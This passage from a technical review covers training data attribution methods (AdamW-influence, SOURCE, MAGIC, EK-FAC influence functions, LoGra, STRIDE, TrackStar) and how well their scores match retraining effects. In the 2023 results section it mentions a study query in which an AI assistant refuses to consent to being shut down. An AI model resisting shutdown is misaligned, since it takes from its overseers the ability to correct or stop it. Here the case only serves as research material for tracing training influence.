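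change in query loss ≈ η ∇L(q) · (I − ηHₖ) ⋯ (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁) ∇L(z).

The formula uses the gradient of z at the step where z is removed and the query's gradient at the end of training. In the four-example model from earlier, each bracket is the factor of 0.75 that shrinks the shift at every step. TracIn omits the brackets. Unlike an influence function, the formula doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it accounts for when the model saw each example.

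Multiplying out the brackets separately for every example would take far too long, so Deng and colleagues work backwards from the last step and build up one matrix that all the examples share. They also replace the exact curvature with an approximation based on the gradients of the examples in each batch.

### Why the SGD formula fails under AdamW

For each parameter, AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

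m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. AdamW rescales both averages to correct for their starting at zero, then moves the parameter by −η m/√v. It also shrinks the parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay (the W in AdamW).

The SGD formula assumes the update is proportional to the gradient, so leaving out an example only subtracts that example's share of the step. Under AdamW, leaving it out also changes v, which sets the size of the step. The changes to m and v carry over into later updates.

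For example, suppose a parameter's gradient is 10 at the first step, with 9 of that coming from example z. At the second step the gradient is 1, whether or not z was in the first. The table shows how far the parameter moves, in multiples of the learning rate, for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 without weight decay.

| Optimiser | Example z | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Included | 10 | 1 | 11 |
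| SGD | Left out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AdamW | Included | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| AdamW | Left out | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under SGD, leaving out z makes the parameter move much less. Under AdamW, the first step is the same length either way, because dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient. At the second step, the large earlier gradient has raised √v more than it raised m, so the parameter moves less if z was included. Leaving out z therefore makes the parameter move slightly farther in total, and the SGD formula gets even the direction of the effect wrong.

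Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, removes z from the gradient and computes the resulting changes in m, v and the parameters. It then carries all three changes forward through each later step, using a larger matrix in place of I − ηH. This takes about three times the computation and memory of the SGD version.

The correction also rules out random projection, the shortcut that TRAK uses, because projection mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately. Deng and colleagues instead did the calculation for a random subset of the parameters. For the language models, they averaged the results over ten subsets.

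### Results with the matching formula

Deng and colleagues tested both formulas on four networks, all trained with AdamW. Two were small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, trained from scratch on a tenth of MNIST. The third was a pretrained GPT-2, which they trained further on Wikipedia text. The fourth was Llama 3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 512 instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset.

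| Network | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| Fully connected | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
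| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

*Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects of single-step removal*

The AdamW formula did better in every row. To check whether it was simply a better formula, Deng and colleagues also trained the two MNIST networks with SGD. The ranking reversed, so each formula worked best for the optimiser it describes. On the convolutional network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.808 and the AdamW formula 0.036.

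Lower learning rates also helped every network in the table. Both formulas are first-order estimates, and larger steps take the parameters further from the point where such an estimate is accurate. In the two-step AdamW example, leaving out z adds 0.25 to the total movement, but a first-order calculation gives only 0.06.

These errors also build up over a run. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, training GPT-2 on twice as many passages of the same length, and so for twice as many steps, cut the AdamW formula's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. On the MNIST networks, the formula ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at the highest of the three learning rates in the table.

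Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. They derived an estimate of the error from this approximation for each example, and on the MNIST networks the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. But some of the error could come from approximating the curvature or, in some cases, from using only a subset of the parameters.

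The AdamW formula's scores were also more useful for choosing training data. In one test, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B and, at each step, kept the half of the candidate examples with the best scores. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct text, was 1.89 with the AdamW formula and 2.03 with the SGD formula.

### Training recipe and network type

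These results suggest that how a network is trained can affect attribution more than the type of layer it uses. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, switching from the SGD formula to the matching AdamW formula raised the correlation by 0.39 on the convolutional network and 0.36 on GPT-2. The difference between the networks was smaller: GPT-2's correlation was higher by 0.25 with the SGD formula and 0.22 with the AdamW formula. Changing only the learning rate on the convolutional network raised the AdamW formula's correlation from 0.090 to 0.791.

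This matters for the older evidence because researchers often use different optimisers for different architectures. If one group tests an SGD-based formula on a ResNet trained with SGD and another tests it on a transformer trained with AdamW, the formula may work less well on the transformer because of the optimiser rather than the architecture.

But the experiments differed in more than layer type, so they don't show that layer type is unimportant or that transformers are easier to attribute. The convolutional network started from random parameters and GPT-2 from pretrained ones, which may change more smoothly during a short run. They also had different tasks, classifying digits and predicting text. The batch sizes that Deng and colleagues report imply that the convolutional network trained for 78 steps and GPT-2, in the rows shown, for 48. In the Llama comparison, the queries were summaries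 of conversations, a different task from the training data. The learning rate was also set to rise gradually over the first 100 steps, but the run lasted only 64, so the rate never reached the values in the table. Separating these causes would require testing every combination of them.

The two MNIST networks are more closely matched because they shared their data, optimiser and number of steps. The AdamW formula worked better on the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, much better on the convolutional network at 10⁻⁴, and equally well on both at 10⁻⁵. The type of network made a difference, but which type gave better results depended on the learning rate.

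### SOURCE

The full formula needs information from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, a less computationally demanding approximation that divides a training run into a few segments. Its main assumption, as summarised in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), is that the curvature and gradients within each segment are stationary and independent from one step to the next. SOURCE can then estimate their averages from a few checkpoints; Bae and colleagues used six.

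Within a segment of K steps, SOURCE replaces the inverse curvature in the influence function. For a direction with curvature σ, it uses

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

in place of 1/σ. Take 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, so that ηK is 10. If the curvature is 2.5, both expressions give 0.4, because training has had time to settle in that direction. If the curvature is 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5. Training has barely moved the parameters in such a flat direction, so removing an example can't have had its full effect yet. As the curvature approaches zero, SOURCE approaches 10, where the influence function would divide by zero. A damping constant of 1/(ηK) has nearly the same effect, which gives a principled way to choose a setting that users otherwise have to tune.

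Segments also make it possible to attribute a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data. In a direction with curvature σ, a later segment multiplies an earlier example's effect by e^(−ηKσ). With the same numbers, fine-tuning would erase almost all of the effect in the direction with curvature 2.5 and keep 90% of it in the direction with curvature 0.01. An ordinary influence function cannot represent pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages.

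Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on tasks including image classification, text classification and language modelling, with networks ranging from a fully connected MNIST classifier with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2 with about 120 million. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than existing methods, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages. They also extended the derivation to optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam. But SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over a segment, whereas AdamW-influence tracks how leaving out one example changes m and v.

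With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes about C times as much computation as influence functions that use the same EK-FAC approximation. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so its computation grows with the number of segments instead. Both versions have to go through the training gradients again for each new query, unless the user stores compressed gradients, as TRAK does.

### MAGIC

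*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by differentiating through the entire training run. It gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and calculates exactly how the query's loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. The calculation starts with the query's gradient at the end of training and moves back one step at a time. At each step, it adds up the effect of the examples in that batch and works out how the loss depends on the state before the step. For Adam, that state includes m and v, so there is no mismatch with the optimiser. The method saves some intermediate states and recomputes the others, because storing them all would take too much memory.

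The resulting scores are still first-order estimates of the effect of removing whole examples. To test them, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a Google language model with roughly two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also scored close to 1 on GPT-2. Its LDS fell as the removed share grew towards 20%.

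These values are much higher than TRAK's LDS values in earlier work, but the test was different. Fixing the starting parameters and data order eliminates the retraining noise that limits an ordinary LDS, and removing 1% of the data instead of half keeps the new model closer to the original. The test also puts TRAK at a disadvantage because TRAK predicts how a typical training run would respond, not one particular run.

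The nearly equal scores on a ResNet and a transformer are good evidence that transformers are not inherently unsuited to first-order attribution. In these experiments, a general failure of first-order estimates on Gemma-2B cannot explain the older methods' poor results there. The two networks are only loosely comparable, though, because the ResNet was trained from scratch, while Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

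MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an example's weight must not sharply change its estimated influence. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and adapting them can take work. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start attribution from there, but then MAGIC cannot measure how the data used in those first steps affected the model.

The main obstacle is the computation MAGIC needs for each query, which Ilyas and Engstrom report is three to five times that of training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But those two methods can reuse most of their work for further queries and MAGIC can't, so 1,000 MAGIC queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. That might be acceptable for a small classifier or a short fine-tuning run,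 but hardly for pretraining a large language model.

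## Influence functions on a language model with 52 billion parameters

MAGIC is impractical for pretraining, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to four pretrained transformers from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Before then, the largest models anyone had applied them to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters.

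Each query was a prompt followed by a completion. A training sequence's score estimates how much the log-probability of the completion would rise if the training set contained one more copy of that sequence. Each sequence was 512 tokens (words or word fragments) long.

### Why the full Hessian is out of reach

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the 2,616-parameter network that Koh and Liang tested in 2017, it has about 6.8 million entries, which fit easily in memory. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has 2.7 × 10²¹. Storing those at two bytes each would take about 38 billion Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

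Treating each layer separately reduces the memory needed, but not by enough. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs has 400 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries and would fill the memory of more than two million H200 GPUs.

Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by using an iterative procedure, LiSSA, to estimate the product of its inverse and one gradient at a time. Each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate estimate often needs thousands of iterations, and the procedure must be rerun for every new query. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which does the heavy computation once per model.

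### EK-FAC for one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to give an output vector. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ. The two short vectors a and g therefore determine the gradients of all 400 million weights in the example layer.

EK-FAC approximates a version of the curvature called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature. For a language model, this equals the average product of pairs of gradients, if the "correct" next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions. The curvature between two weights is therefore the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. The calculation has five steps:

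1. Run the model on a sample of training text. Average the products of pairs of inputs into a matrix A, and the products of pairs of output gradients into a matrix S. For the example layer, A and S have 1.7 billion entries between them.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Pairing an eigenvector of A with one of S gives a direction in the space of weights, and there are as many pairs as weights.
3. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions. These are the corrected eigenvalues.
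4. Add damping to each one. Grosse and colleagues used a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.
5. Rewrite the query's gradient in terms of these directions, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue, and convert the result back.

An older method, K-FAC, skips the third step and multiplies the eigenvalues of A by those of S. This assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Half the time, the input is (2, 0) and the output gradient is (1, 0). The other half, the input is (0, 1) and the output gradient is (0, 2), so the assumption fails. Each direction in this example is a single weight.

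| Weight | K-FAC | EK-FAC | EK-FAC with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |

*Estimated curvature*

K-FAC gives the highest curvature to the weight from input 1 to output 2, although that weight's gradient is always zero. EK-FAC gets the curvature of all four weights right in this case. In a real layer, EK-FAC still uses K-FAC's directions, so it misses any interaction between them. It also ignores interactions between layers.

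The eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues for the example layer contain 2.1 billion numbers, more than five times the number of weights in the layer. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the interactions between blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, this changed the scores only slightly.

### Weights shared across tokens and image positions

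The description so far assumes that the layer processes one input per training example. But a transformer applies the same weights to every token in a sequence, as a convolutional network reuses its filters across an image. The gradient for a training example is therefore a sum with one term per token or position, and the curvature depends on how those terms are related.

The curvature would be 512 times that of a single token if the terms for 512 tokens were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Rescaling can correct for either case, but the correlation between tokens probably varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the terms may be nearly independent in directions related to grammar but stay correlated across a long passage in directions related to a document's topic.

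Convolutional networks posed this difficulty before transformers did. Researchers extended K-FAC to them in 2016 by making further assumptions about how positions are related, but Grosse and colleagues were unsure those assumptions suited transformers. They computed A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues using the full gradient, summed over all tokens. This makes the curvature along each direction correct on average, even if the directions are imperfect. Vision-language models raise the same issue because they process image patches and text tokens together.

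### The parameters and text that Grosse and colleagues left out

Grosse and colleagues computed influence using only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the rest of the model as fixed, including the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. They acknowledge that this probably misses some influence. Leaving out attention is a significant omission when comparing architectures, because convolutional networks lack attention layers.

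EK-FAC makes the curvature feasible to approximate, but every candidate training sequence still needs its own gradient. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

The first was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query under a variant of BM25, a standard text-search formula that scores text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. This is fast, but it removes any sequence that influences the query without sharing its vocabulary.

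The second was to scan unfiltered text for many queries at once. Each training gradient then has to be computed only once, but all the query gradients have to fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues fit hundreds of queries in memory by compressing each query's gradient matrix to rank 32, which barely changed the scores. For the example layer, this means storing 1.6 million numbers instead of 400 million. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. That was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some sequences with more influence than any they found.

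### Checks on smaller models

Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Bae and colleagues had shown that influence functions approximate. They did not retrain any language model for this check because it would have been too expensive.

Grosse and colleagues measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the PBRF on small fully connected networks, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and the 810-million-parameter language model. In every case, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA in far less time, and both did better than gradient similarity. The benefit of correcting for curvature therefore carried over from a convolutional network to a transformer. But the language model test covered only five queries, and its PBRF values were approximate because the researchers could not be sure of solving for the PBRF accurately in a model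 of that size.

The top-ranked text also looked more relevant with the curvature correction. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of gradient similarity's top 50.

Grosse and colleagues did not compare their influence estimates for the three larger models with the PBRF or with retraining. They also say that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training that people want to understand.

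### What the scores showed in 2023

The link between a query and its most influential training text became more abstract as models grew. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short runs of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer asks its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

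Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, the top training sequences included text about a lawsuit over lift-cable clips on the smallest model and worked mathematics on the largest. English sequences that influenced an English query had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but their effect increased with model size. Simple factual queries were an exception, because even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

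The evidence is limited because the abstract patterns appear most clearly in the model furthest in size from the one that Grosse and colleagues checked. They also usually set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether this influence was real or an error in the method. Many of the queries came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, whereas the scores describe pretrained models. The scores can help explain how pretraining made a response possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

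Influence was concentrated, but no single sequence dominated. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored as high as 1, and few exceeded 0.1. For famous quotations, by contrast, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same passage.

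On average, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the largest model. Scoring only the last layer, as researchers often did with image classifiers, would therefore miss much of it. The middle layers tended to pick out the most abstract connections.

Influence also depended heavily on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and scored the influence of made-up training sentences on it. Paraphrases scored highly if the name came last, but if it came first, the score dropped to that of the name alone. Translation showed a similar effect. An English passage followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

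Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to make predictions, so an update to one does not carry over to the other. But influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so these scores would not show it if a model might still learn to connect the two orders over a long training run.

These results are from 2023, and the models tested were already far smaller than the largest at the time. Researchers have since greatly reduced the computation required and begun testing the calculations on larger models.

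### Compressing gradients with LoGra

LoGra makes it practical to store the training gradients so that later queries can reuse them. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoGra applies random projections to a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, before multiplying them together. If the projections reduce each to 64 numbers, the gradient for the example layer shrinks from 400 million numbers to 64 × 64, or 4,096. The two projection matrices need 3.2 million entries, whereas a single matrix that projected the whole gradient to the same length, as TRAK does, would need 1.6 trillion.

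For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 196 such layers, each training sequence then takes up about 1.6 megabytes at two bytes per number. Ten million sequences would fit in 16 terabytes.

Grosse and colleagues warned that projection might work poorly for influence functions, because dividing by the curvature makes most directions about equally important. The removal tests below suggest that how well projection works depends on the model.

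### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian altogether. They sample many sets of parameters from the region around the trained model, favouring those with low training loss. If parameter changes that raise the loss on training example z also tend to raise the loss on query q, then removing z should harm q. The estimate is simply the covariance of the two losses across the samples:

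leave-one-out effect ≈ Cov(L(q, θ), L(z, θ)), with θ sampled in proportion to e^(−nR(θ)).

Near a minimum, the sampled parameters have covariance H⁻¹/n, so to first order the expression above reduces to the ordinary influence formula, (1/n) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z). In the earlier four-example model, the sampled slopes have mean 2 and variance 0.1. The covariance for example B is −0.395, compared with −0.40 from the influence function and a true effect of −0.42.

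This approach needs no separate gradient for each training example and keeps some of the effects that a first-order formula drops. But it must compute the loss on every candidate example for every sample, and with too few samples the covariances are noisy. In a large network, the sampler also needs a penalty that keeps it close to the trained parameters, which acts much like damping.

### How fast the calculations have become

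dattri-LLM is a software library that makes existing attribution methods faster. It can store a gradient as its two factors, the inputs and the output gradients for each token, or as the full matrix. For the example layer and a 512-token sequence, the factors take up 25.6 million numbers instead of 400 million. The factors are also cheaper to compare when sequences are short, and the full matrix is cheaper when sequences are long or when there are many comparisons to make. The library estimates the number of operations for each layer and chooses the cheaper option, which doesn't change the scores.

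Liu and colleagues measured its speed on Alibaba's Qwen models, using four H200 GPUs and projections to 64 dimensions. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. With EK-FAC, it processed 337 training sequences per second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 84 for one with 7 billion and 5.6 for one with 110 billion. Scanning 10 million sequences with the largest model would take about three weeks. In these runs, they measured speed and memory but did not check whether the scores were correct.

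### Removal tests up to seven billion parameters

Liu and colleagues tested accuracy separately on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each pretrained model on 512 short passages from Wikipedia for 16 AdamW updates. For 50 of these passages, they measured how single-step removal changed the loss on 64 other passages. Deng and colleagues used the same test to evaluate AdamW-influence.

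| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 parameters per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 parameters per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |

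*Spearman correlation between scores and measured effects. AdamW-influence with a subset of parameters averages ten random subsets. A dash means that the method exceeded the memory or disk limit on a machine with one GPU.*

Every method in the table that was tested on more than one model did worse on the larger ones. TrackStar, a gradient method designed for tracing facts to pretraining text, also scored lower on both larger models than on GPT-2. But the models come from different families with different pretraining, so size may not be the only cause. AdamW-influence may have declined partly because it uses a fixed number of parameters per layer, which is a smaller share of a larger network, but this can't explain the decline for EK-FAC with full gradients.

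Projection barely reduced EK-FAC's correlation on the two smaller models, but on OLMo-3-7B the correlation fell from 0.402 to 0.303. Projection also cut the time for 64 queries on that model from 57 minutes to about two, so many users would accept the lower correlation.

EK-FAC is at some disadvantage in this test because it doesn't account for when the model was trained on each passage or how AdamW scales its updates. The test also provides little evidence about pretraining, because the 512 passages contain only about 65,000 tokens and the models had finished pretraining before they were trained on any of them.

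### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

If a small model's attribution scores matched a large model's, researchers could use the small one and save most of the computation. Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) explored this in their work on small-to-large generalization. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines how outsiders can choose a proxy for a model when they know its training data but cannot inspect the model itself.

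Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy approximated the target's attribution scores well if it had the same type of architecture, even at a different size. Proxies with a different, randomly chosen type of architecture failed, even when trained to imitate the target's outputs. This is evidence that architecture affects which training examples matter, and that scores from a ResNet are a poor guide to a transformer trained on the same data.

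The change in influential text between 810 million and 52 billion parameters may be compatible with the success of small proxies, despite the apparent conflict. A proxy might predict how a model responds to large changes in its training data and still rank the wrong documents highest for a particular query. Someone could then rely on the proxy to choose between two datasets, but not to find the source of a particular sentence.

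Zhang and colleagues also found that scores from untrained models were somewhat informative. That could save computation, but it also means that a method can have an LDS above zero without using anything a particular model has learned. They conclude that the LDS cannot evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint.

### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, June 2026) does not use parameter gradients. Like datamodels, it infers each example's effect from the effects of many overlapping subsets of the training data, but it simulates retraining by adjusting the outputs of one fixed model.

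For subset k, the adjusted output on text x is

oₖ(x) = o(x) + B(h(x)) aₖ,

where o(x) is the model's original output, before conversion to probabilities, and h(x) is its internal activity at a chosen layer. B is a small network that all the subsets share, and aₖ is a matrix specific to subset k. Training adjusts B and the matrices so that each aₖ improves predictions on its own subset, leaves predictions on other text mostly unchanged, and produces effects that roughly add up across examples.

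For a new query, STRIDE applies each adjustment and records how much the query's loss falls. It then looks for a score for each training example, such that the scores in each subset add up to the reduction recorded for that subset. Many sets of scores would fit, because there are far more examples than subsets. STRIDE therefore uses the same kind of penalty as datamodels to set most scores to zero. This gives a unique answer if only a few examples matter and each example appears in a suitable mix of subsets.

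Dagli and colleagues describe the adjustments as fitted to the effects of retraining, but the fitting procedure uses no retrained models. The procedure relies on the assumption that improving predictions on a subset has effects similar to training on that subset. They tested the method with the LDS on four versions of Nanochat, a small open-source language model, pretrained on between 2.7 and 18.2 billion tokens. They used 500 queries and obtained the ground truth from 256 subsets of the pretraining data.

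| Method | 286 million | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours at 1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activity (RDS) | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 24 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8 |
| General text similarity (GTE) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116 |
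| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 10 |

*LDS by number of parameters*

STRIDE scored highest at every model size. AirRep, which trains a text encoder to predict influence, came second wherever it could finish. Dagli and colleagues extrapolated the running times for AirRep and LoGra from partial runs. In the text, they list LoGra among the methods that could not finish at 1.38 billion parameters, so its score at that size may be unreliable.

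All these correlations are low. GTE does not use the attributed model, yet its scores were close to LoGra's at the three smaller sizes and higher at the largest. Most of what LoGra detected could therefore have been similarity between texts. No method's score fell steadily as the models grew, so the test gives no evidence that attribution gets harder between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters.

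Dagli and colleagues also ran a more direct test, with less encouraging results. They briefly trained each model on the examples that STRIDE ranked highest for a query, and compared the effect on the query with that of training on random examples. STRIDE's examples did better in ten of twelve comparisons, but for the three larger models the advantage never exceeded 0.004 in log-probability.

STRIDE's assumption that few examples matter is also questionable. STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to between 53 and 56 training examples per query, out of more than a million, whereas Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over a great many sequences. Dagli and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to the concentration of STRIDE's scores on a few examples, but the penalty would tend to concentrate them anyway.

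The ranking of methods also changed with the setting. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, LoGra had the highest LDS, followed by TracIn and then STRIDE, but STRIDE did better than LoGra in language model pretraining.

### The gap between computing scores and checking them

Researchers have computed scores for much larger models than they have been able to check by changing the training data.

| Source | Largest model scored | Largest model checked by changing the training data | Type of check |
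|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | None | PBRF only, at 810 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 7 billion | Single-step removal in a run of 16 updates |
| Dagli and colleagues | 32 billion | 1.38 billion | LDS with 256 subsets |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, Dagli and colleagues only looked at whether the top-ranked text seemed plausible.

Even the 1.38-billion-parameter check would take a lot of computation if it used complete retraining. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If each of the 256 models trained on half of the 18.2 billion tokens, together they would need about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or more than seven months on one H100 GPU at its peak speed. Dagli and colleagues report using a machine with a single H100, so their ground-truth models may have trained for much less time than the original. For the 52-billion-parameter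 model, an LDS based on 256 models, each trained on half of the data, would take as much computation as pretraining it 128 times.

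## Tracing facts and grammar to pretraining text

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model again without particular documents, so some test attribution methods on something a language model has already learned, such as a fact or a rule of grammar. They check whether the model learned it from the pretraining text with the highest influence scores. Facts and grammar suit this test because a person can say in advance which sentences should matter. But a sentence that states a fact may not be what causes a model to recall it.

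### How TrackStar searches a whole corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a gradient method that can search an entire pretraining corpus. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of English web text, and scored all 365 million passages in C4 (160 billion tokens) for thousands of factual queries.

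TrackStar turns every passage and every query into a vector in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings. For a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", only the answer counts towards the loss.
2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the optimiser's estimate of that parameter's average squared gradient. This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating.
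3. Project the result randomly to 65,536 numbers, in the same way as LoGra.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of average products between entries of the projected gradients and stands in for the curvature.
5. Scale the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's vector. Each vector contains half of the curvature correction, so the product contains R⁻¹, as in an influence function. The last step keeps long passages, which tend to have large gradients, from ranking highly for almost any query.

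When Chang and colleagues estimated R from training text alone, many of the top passages resembled the question only in wording. They therefore gave the queries' own gradients a weight of at least 90% in R, which reduces the influence of whatever the queries have in common. The stored vectors for C4 took up 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for new queries.

### Stating a fact and causing its recall

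Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts in two ways. They first checked how highly it ranked text that states the fact. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked passage stating the fact comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

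They searched C4 and a set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, in which those stating facts were already marked. For comparison, they used BM25, a text-search formula based on shared words, and Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
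| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Marked fact-stating sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. Even the marked sentences had less effect than TrackStar's passages.

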